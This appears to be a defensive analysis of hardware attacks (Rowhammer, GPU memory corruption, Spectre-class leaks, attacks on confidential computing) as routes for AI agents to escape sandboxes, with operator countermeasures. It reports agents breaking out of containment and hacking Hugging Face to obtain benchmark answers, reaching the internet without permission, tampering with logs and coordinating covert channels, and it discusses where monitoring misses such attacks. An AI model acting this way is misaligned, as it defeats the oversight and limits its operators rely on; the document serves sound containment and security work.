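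Both counts can miss errors. The card replaces a row only after it detects an error it can't correct, so silent errors don't add to the count of replaced rows. The count of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand and then largely stops rising. An alert set at a few dozen errors would go off well before that, so the limit mainly makes it hard to judge how large an attack was.

When the IOMMU is on, a strict rule of removing the suspect program after the first detected error might work well. The GPUThor tests with ECC produced 94 detected errors and one silent error. If these had come in random order, the silent error would have come first only about 1% of the time, so an operator following the rule would probably have acted in time. This estimate is based on a single card, and another card might produce silent errors more often. With the IOMMU off, the alert would come too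 late, because an attacker can take over the host before the card shuts down.

False alarms are likely because memory errors also occur without an attack. If ordinary faults caused a burst of errors on 0.1% of the servers in a 10,000-server cluster each day, the operator would get ten false alarms a day, or 3,650 a year, and could easily overlook a real attack among them.

The operator could investigate each alarm by moving the agent to an otherwise empty server. If errors began there on the same day, an ordinary fault would be a poor explanation, because under these invented figures the second server has a one-in-a-thousand chance of developing one that day. The test adds little work, since a module with many errors probably needs replacing anyway.

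Watching for unusually heavy memory use would give an earlier warning but probably more false alarms. Loughlin and colleagues cite evidence that some ordinary cloud programs already open rows often enough to cause bit flips in vulnerable memory. They add that errors can leak data even when ECC repairs them, so an alarm based on repaired errors may come after an attacker has learned something.

Error counts give no warning of side channels, which leave the contents of memory unchanged.

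### What confidential computing protects

Confidential computing protects a guest from its host, which is the opposite of a sandbox's purpose, though vendors often promote it as a stronger form of isolation. *Mior* (2026) explains that ordinary virtual machines rely on the hypervisor to keep tenants apart, while AMD's confidential computing technology, SEV-SNP, is meant to protect a guest even from the hypervisor. SEV-SNP encrypts the guest's memory and controls access to it in hardware. The processor can also sign an attestation report that shows the guest's owner what software the guest started with.

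An agent inside a confidential virtual machine can run the same programs as an agent in an ordinary one, including attacks on shared caches or memory. Containment may become harder, because the operator can no longer inspect the agent's memory from the host.

Some providers use the term more broadly. AWS also uses it for dividing a customer's workload into more-trusted and less-trusted parts, as with Nitro Enclaves. This division does help with containment if the agent is in the less-trusted part.

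AMD's SEV-SNP is designed to protect a guest virtual machine from the host it runs on. *StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that breaks this protection. The researchers used control of the host to alter the guest's stack pointer, the value a processor uses to keep track of a program's working data. They recovered a private key, bypassed a password login and gained administrator rights in the guest. The attack affects AMD's Zen 1 to Zen 5 processors when simultaneous multithreading (SMT) is on. An announcement from the security institute CISPA (Theobald, 2026) reports that AMD had already released updates by January.

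The attacks Mior and Skyfall became public in November. Both need control of the hypervisor, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). Mior also needs control of the BIOS (the firmware that starts the server) and of a device such as a graphics card. Mior left part of a confidential guest's protection inactive when the server started. The researchers could then read and change the guest's memory, and succeeded in all 1,000 attempts on a server with a Zen 5 processor. They also made a malicious guest produce the attestation report of a harmless one.

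Skyfall only reads data. The researchers used it to recover a guest's register contents and a disk-encryption key, though they had modified the test guest to make the key easier to capture. According to the *SKYFALL* website, the attack can also expose other protected data inside the processor, including decrypted updates to its built-in software.

None of the three attacks helps an agent escape from a guest, because the attacker already controls the host when the attack begins. The Mior paper notes that its attack gives no new power over ordinary virtual machines, which already trust their host.

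Fixes for these leaks have to pass through several companies. AMD lists 12 August as the date for its own fixes for Mior and Skyfall, but it planned to give server makers the Skyfall firmware in November and the Mior firmware in December. Customers then have to wait for their server's maker to release an update.

### When confidential computing still helps

Confidential guests are useful after an agent has taken control of a host. If an agent breaks out through a GPU and gains administrator rights on a server with ten other guests, it can read all the memory of any ordinary guest. To read a confidential guest's memory, it needs a second attack like StackWarp or Skyfall, and the known ones won't work if the operator has installed the updates. Mior would be harder still because it requires control of the BIOS, which an agent doesn't automatically get by controlling the hypervisor.

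An operator would therefore gain most by putting other tenants' data and any model weights in confidential guests, and the agent in an ordinary guest that the operator can monitor. An attacker who took over the host could still shut down the confidential guests. Weights in use on a GPU also need protection there, and Lin and colleagues cite work showing that traffic between a processor and a GPU can leak data even with confidential computing. Confidential guests can also be inconvenient, because Google can't move some of them to another server while they are running and instead restarts them during maintenance, about every four to six weeks.

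People with physical access to a server are another weakness. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a small device that someone can attach to a server's memory within minutes. It interferes with confidential guests on both Intel and AMD machines by making some changes to memory disappear. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that SEV-SNP is not designed to stop physical attacks. Physical attacks matter a good deal to a customer who distrusts a data centre's staff, but an agent limited to software cannot install such a device.

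### Moving a sandbox from a GPU server to a CPU host

Suppose a company runs a coding agent in a container on a rented server with an RTX A6000. ECC is off, and other customers take turns on the card. The agent edits and tests web software, so it doesn't need a GPU. The company moves the container to a dedicated server that has no GPU and holds no model weights or long-lived credentials. The agent still reaches its language model over the network. The table lists which attacks remain possible.

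| Attack | Shared GPU server | Dedicated CPU host |
|---|---|---|
| Taking over the host through GPU memory | Possible | Removed |
| Damaging another customer's model on the card | Possible | Removed |
| Reading leftover data or timing on a shared GPU | Possible if the card has such a leak | Removed |
| Cache and Spectre-class leaks between customers | Possible | Removed |
| Leaks and covert channels between the company's own agents | Possible | Remain if the agents share the host |
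| Spectre-class leaks from the host's kernel | Possible if unpatched | Remain, with fewer secrets to read |
| Rowhammer in main memory | Possible on vulnerable modules | Remains, but can't damage other customers' data |
| Timing leaks in the model's serving software | Possible if customers share its cache | Remain |
| Escape through a software flaw | Possible | Remains |

Removing the GPU eliminates every published route from a GPU to the host, along with all direct contact with other customers on the server. Because this doesn't rely on a particular patch, it also rules out attacks on that GPU that nobody has discovered yet. It doesn't make the container itself any stronger.

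The company could next put each agent in its own virtual machine, which would confine a kernel leak such as Branch Target Reuse to that agent's guest. Leaks like VMScape would still be possible on an unpatched host, and some risk from Rowhammer would remain. Chen, Zhang and Zhang (2025) used Rowhammer to get from a guest into the hypervisor, though only on one very specific system. They call their attack a proof of concept rather than an immediate threat. Siloz is designed to prevent this kind of attack by keeping the host's memory away from the guests'.

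An agent that trains or tests models needs GPUs, but its sandbox could stay on the CPU host and send only the GPU jobs to a separate server. That server would have one user per card, ECC and the IOMMU switched on, and no credentials or valuable weights. The jobs are still untrusted code, so the company should plan for the possibility that the server might be compromised. Google already enforces part of this separation by not allowing virtual machines without GPUs on its dedicated GPU servers.

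## The case for a containment risk, premise by premise

Separate servers, whole GPUs and stronger memory protection all cost money, so an operator has to judge whether agents are likely enough to attack the hardware to justify the expense. The argument that they are has five premises.

1. The agent's code shares hardware with something worth reaching.
2. That hardware has a flaw an attacker can use.
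3. The agent can use the flaw under real conditions.
4. The agent would try, on its own account or at a user's direction.
5. The operator would not stop it in time.

All five premises must be true before an agent can steal data or take over a host this way, so an operator can prevent the attack by making any one of them false. Fewer premises need to be true if two agents only want to signal each other, because a covert channel works even on hardware with no flaw.

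Multiplying separate probability estimates for the five premises would be misleading, because the premises depend on each other. A more capable agent, for example, is better at using a flaw and probably also better at avoiding detection.

### Sharing hardware with something worth reaching

Cloud providers put different customers on the same server by default, and the Cloud Run studies showed that an attacker can cheaply get onto the same server as a chosen victim. AI companies' own precautions don't always prevent this sharing. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* notes that the agents in OpenAI's October test ran in separate virtual machines, with no permitted network link or shared files, but still shared the underlying hardware.

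However, the operator decides what else runs on the server and can limit it to almost nothing. Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) compared five sandbox products in *AI Code Sandboxes*, for a company that runs untrusted code on its own machines and has no other customers to protect. They left out hardware side channels and leaks between tenants, and warned that readers with other concerns will need evidence from elsewhere.

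Even a company like that usually has something on the server worth reaching, such as the credentials the host uses to fetch its jobs. If the company runs several agents there, they could also work together. Some sharing is therefore normal, but it is also the premise that an operator can most easily make false, because an operator can end the sharing without knowing what flaws the hardware has.

### A flaw that an attacker can use

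Researchers published ten Spectre-class leaks in a little over three years, and much of the memory in use has a weakness that no update can fix. Servers without any hardware flaws are probably rare.

The flaw must also be usable, which is a stricter requirement. Patching promptly closes the published leaks, and some hardware has passed every test so far. Lin and colleagues found no bit flips on an RTX 3080, a consumer card, in the GPUHammer tests. Kaspersky describes attacks on a server through its GPU as largely theoretical and says the GPUThor researchers did not manage to run code of their choice by corrupting memory.

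Kaspersky is too dismissive here, since the GPUThor paper reports gaining administrator control of a host with an RTX A6000 while error correction was on. Kaspersky is right that nobody has extended the attack to newer accelerators.

Heckel and colleagues estimate that 10% to 20% of machines have main memory that today's automated Rowhammer tools can attack, and that better tools might raise this to between 20% and 40%. Those figures come mostly from volunteers' computers, so an operator would learn more by checking its own hardware. This premise is true for the affected models of GDDR card but remains uncertain for fully patched processors and HBM accelerators.

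### Using the flaw under real conditions

The most direct evidence that agents can exploit shared hardware comes from OpenAI's red-team test and the uGen experiments, but neither involved an unwilling victim on an unfamiliar machine.

Even published attacks often fail on machines other than the one they were developed on. Fayolle and colleagues write that hardware side channels are intrinsically difficult to reproduce and that test conditions vary between papers. They add that testing against a flaw manufacturers patched long ago has limited relevance to modern systems.

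Rowhammer has the same problem. In the volunteers' study, even when the tools got past the preparatory step, fewer than a third of the results showed any bit flips. All the tools that worked well against DDR4 also relied on a memory setting that an ordinary user normally can't switch on.

Those tools follow a fixed procedure, though, and stop when a machine differs from what their developers expected. An agent can read the error, rewrite the program and try again, as a human expert would. No one has tested whether this would work often enough to matter. Indirect evidence comes from software attacks. Folkerts and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute found that models got further through a multi-step attack on a corporate network when they could use more computing power. Andronchik and Lokhmakov, who cite this work, report that the improvement showed no sign of levelling off and that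 the best run completed 22 of 32 steps.

This premise has the least direct support of the five. It is also the most likely to change as models improve, and an operator cannot prevent that.

### Whether the agent would try

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke out of their sandboxes and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Kahn, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, 2026). Nobody had told them to. The Decoder reports that they were trying to get the solutions to a cybersecurity benchmark, and that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. Anthropic and Meta have since said that their models also hacked real systems during testing (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

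An agent doesn't need a motive of its own if a customer tells it to attack. OpenAI trains its models to refuse harmful requests, but acknowledges that no system can guarantee that all misuse is prevented without severely limiting defensive work. Hardware attacks are a good example of this difficulty because a customer testing whether a rented server is vulnerable, which is what uGen is for, needs much the same program as one attacking it.

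These incidents are weaker evidence about ordinary coding agents. The July agents were working on hacking tasks and trying to improve their scores, while an agent asked to repair a web page has no comparable reason to attack the server's memory. OpenAI also notes that models in its research environments may not have completed their safety training, so they may behave worse than the models it sells.

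*SideKernel* instead assumes that the agent is hostile and has full privileges inside its sandbox, and calls the reason for its hostility immaterial. This assumption is sensible for sandbox designers, who can't check an agent's motives in advance, but it isn't evidence of how often agents turn hostile.

Existing evidence shows that some agents will break rules to finish a task, but not whether they would choose a hardware attack to do it. That may depend mainly on whether anything easier is available.

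### Whether the operator would stop it in time

In September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models for the second time in three months, after an agent under test gained internet access without permission. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reports the failed shutdown.

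In July, OpenAI missed some early signals of the Hugging Face break-in that it acknowledges "could have triggered an earlier response", according to its technical report, quoted by Axios. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one.

Monitoring can still help. OpenAI expanded its monitoring after July, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), and the September alert came quickly. A working shutdown could have ended the incident after 15 minutes. Neither VMScape nor the average ECC.fail attempt would have succeeded in that time.

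But the September alarm concerned network access, and many hardware attacks would not set off that kind of alarm. Tom's Hardware notes, for example, that network monitoring would miss a channel like the one between OpenAI's red-team agents. Some attacks, such as the one on Cloudflare Workers, are also quick enough to finish before anyone could respond.

### The case that software routes are easier

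Many security experts accept that hardware attacks are possible but think they add little risk because attackers have simpler options. Schneier (2025), in *Ubuntu Disables Spectre/Meltdown Protections*, agreed with Ubuntu's decision to disable some of its protections against these attacks. He argued that the attacks are hard to get working, that extracting useful data with them isn't easy, and that there are "way easier ways to attack systems".

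The public record of 2026 supports him. Campus Technology reports that software vulnerabilities and stolen credentials were enough for the Hugging Face break-in, and Kahn reports no hardware attack in the September incident either.

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark whose designers deliberately gave containers wrong settings, excessive privileges and flawed kernels. Capable models could find and exploit these weaknesses.

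Weaknesses like these are common outside the laboratory too. In its cybersecurity plan, OpenAI lists ageing systems, inconsistent patching and insecurely designed software among the long-standing problems that attackers can exploit, and warns that attackers don't need the most advanced models to cause real harm. Sandbox products can also be slow to patch. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that the developers of the underlying isolation software generally had a fix ready on the day they disclosed a flaw, but the products built on that software took between zero and more than 471 days to adopt newer versions.

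An operator with a limited budget should therefore start with software, credentials and settings. The harder question is what happens afterwards.

Suppose that 99 of every 100 escapes use software and one uses hardware. If the operator closes the routes behind 90 of the software escapes, hardware's share rises from one in 100 to one in ten. This rise alone would not make the operator less safe, because the number of hardware escapes stays the same, but further work on software can prevent at most nine of the remaining ten escapes.

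The absolute number could also rise if agents turn to hardware when the easy routes are closed. Some operators are now closing those routes. OpenAI, for example, no longer lets its frontier models use the internet during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). The October red-team test shows that agents can switch to hardware when they have no permitted route. But OpenAI had asked them to look for a route, so the test doesn't show how often they would switch unprompted.

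Another objection, from a reader of Schneier's blog, is that calling these attacks a minor problem assumes researchers have already found every kind. Researchers have steadily found new leaks since 2018, which supports this objection.

Schneier's view will probably remain right for most companies for some time. Many software flaws remain unpatched, and an agent facing an unpatched kernel does not need Rowhammer. His argument is weakest for an operator that has cut its agents off from the network and updates its software promptly.

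A company can patch its software in days, but memory it buys now may stay in service for a decade. The hardware it chooses therefore has to suit the agents and software of the 2030s, when there may be fewer easy ways to escape containment.

### How agents differ from human attackers

Many arguments about AI and security are based on the assumption that an agent is a faster, cheaper and more persistent version of a human intruder. Evidence supports part of this assumption.

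Agents have been persistent, at least on software tasks. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a six-day investigation at OpenAI of the Hugging Face attack, which the agents had coordinated over several days. In his summary of the investigation, Greenblatt reports that within four hours the agents had developed a cheat that worked across the benchmark, and that they then worked for days on getting the scoring system to accept it. It is only an assumption that they would be as patient with hardware, where hours of work may produce no sign of progress.

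The number of copies is well documented. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes took part in the unsanctioned communication, and most criminal groups could not assemble that many people. But 1,200 copies of one model are less useful than 1,200 different experts, because the copies tend to make the same mistakes. Nobody has measured how much extra copies would help with a hardware attack.

Evidence supports the low-cost premise for parts of the work. A uGen demonstration of Spectre cost a few dollars. Andronchik and Lokhmakov cite research in which an adversary improved an agent's score on a set of hacking exercises by more than 40% for at most $36 of computing. Neither figure includes the work of inventing a hardware attack, which took two person-years for Phoenix.

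Access is the clearest difference, because a coding agent starts with permission to run code. But a human who rents a server in the same cloud can also run code there, and can choose the provider and launch hundreds of containers to find a victim.

Agents are at a serious disadvantage because their operator can record every command they run and often the reasoning behind it. Investigators compiled such a record after the Hugging Face attack. Cloud providers have no comparable record of a human customer's plans. The operator's advantage depends on reliable records, however, and Greenblatt reports that the agents tried to tamper with logs.

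### What a small chance means across 1,000 servers

The number of copies matters because an attack that nearly always fails may still succeed somewhere. In an example with invented numbers, an agent on each of 1,000 servers attempts a hardware attack that has a 0.1% chance of success. If the results are independent, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 37%. The chance of at least one success is

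1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Vulnerabilities are correlated across real servers because operators buy the same processors and memory in large batches and install the same updates on all of them. A patch that blocks an attack on one server blocks it on every identical server, and a flaw that the patch misses remains on all of them.

The volunteers' Rowhammer study contains good evidence of such clustering. Among the memory modules that Heckel and colleagues could assess, bits flipped in 32% of Samsung modules and 29% of SK Hynix modules, but only 2.4% of Micron modules. Of the 59 affected modules that ran at one particular speed, 54 came from a single institution's computer rooms.

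The 0.1% therefore combines two uncertainties: whether the attack works on this type of hardware at all, and whether it happens to succeed on a given server. Only the second varies between identical machines. The table divides the 0.1% between the two in four ways, again with invented numbers. In every row, the average number of successes across the 1,000 servers is one.

| Chance that the attack works on this hardware | Chance on each server if it does | Chance of at least one success | Average number of servers lost if there is any success |
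|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 63% | 1.6 |
| 50% | 0.2% | 43% | 2.3 |
| 1% | 10% | 1% | 100 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 0.1% | 1,000 |

In a uniform fleet, the chance that anything goes wrong is lower than the 63% in the top row, but much more could go wrong at once than that figure suggests. A Spectre-class leak probably belongs near the bottom of the table, because the flaw is in the processor's design. Rowhammer belongs higher up, because the weak cells are in different places on every module.

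Buying several kinds of hardware would make it more likely that some server is vulnerable, but it would limit how many servers an attacker could take over with one method. A uniform fleet would be more dangerous if agents shared what they learned, since once one succeeded, the others would know what to try. Uniformity would also help the operator if it noticed that first success, because one fix would protect every server.

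### Three settings compared

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, treats research, internal use and release to customers as separate problems with separate safeguards. Which of the five premises hold also depends on where an agent runs. The table compares a public coding service, an internal research cluster, and a dedicated high-security host that runs one agent and holds no model weights or long-lived credentials.

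| Premise | Public coding service | Internal research cluster | Dedicated high-security host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something worth reaching | Yes, other customers' data | Yes, if weights, credentials or other agents are nearby | Very little beyond the host itself |
| A usable flaw | Possible, mainly an unpatched or unreported leak | Possible, and likely with affected GDDR cards | Possible, but the operator can choose the hardware |
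| Ability to use it | Unproven, and short sessions limit the time | Unproven, but the agent has the most time and computing power | Unproven |
| Willingness to try | Likely for some users | Documented for software attacks | Depends on the agent, and best assumed |
| Failure to stop it | Plausible for leaks | Plausible, given the record of 2026 | Less likely, with one machine to watch |

A public coding service has the most people with a reason to attack it. Anyone can open an account, and an attacker may want another customer's source code or access token. The demonstration on Cloudflare Workers is the nearest published parallel. The service's models have at least completed their safety training, so a customer who wants to attack the hardware has to get past their refusals or write the program without their help.

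In a research cluster, the agents themselves are the main concern. No outside users share the machines, but the models are newer and more capable, some haven't finished safety training, and they may run for days on servers with GPUs. All of the well-documented incidents at OpenAI happened in settings like this. The operator also has more control than a public service does, because it owns the whole cluster, can keep sandboxes away from weights, and doesn't have to give the agents internet access to satisfy a customer. Whether hardware is a serious risk there depends largely on how much of that control the operator uses. An operator that chooses to run sandboxes and model servers on the same machines makes the first premise true.

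On the dedicated host, the first premise nearly fails. An agent might still take over the machine, particularly one with a GPU, but it would find no other tenant and no weights to steal. If the host also has no network connection, the agent can't send anything out until someone moves data off the machine or connects it to something else. The operator would then need to wipe the host before using it again and treat any file that leaves it as untrusted. Putting a second agent on the host to save money would bring back the risk of a covert channel, and storing an access key there for convenience would give the agent something worth stealing.
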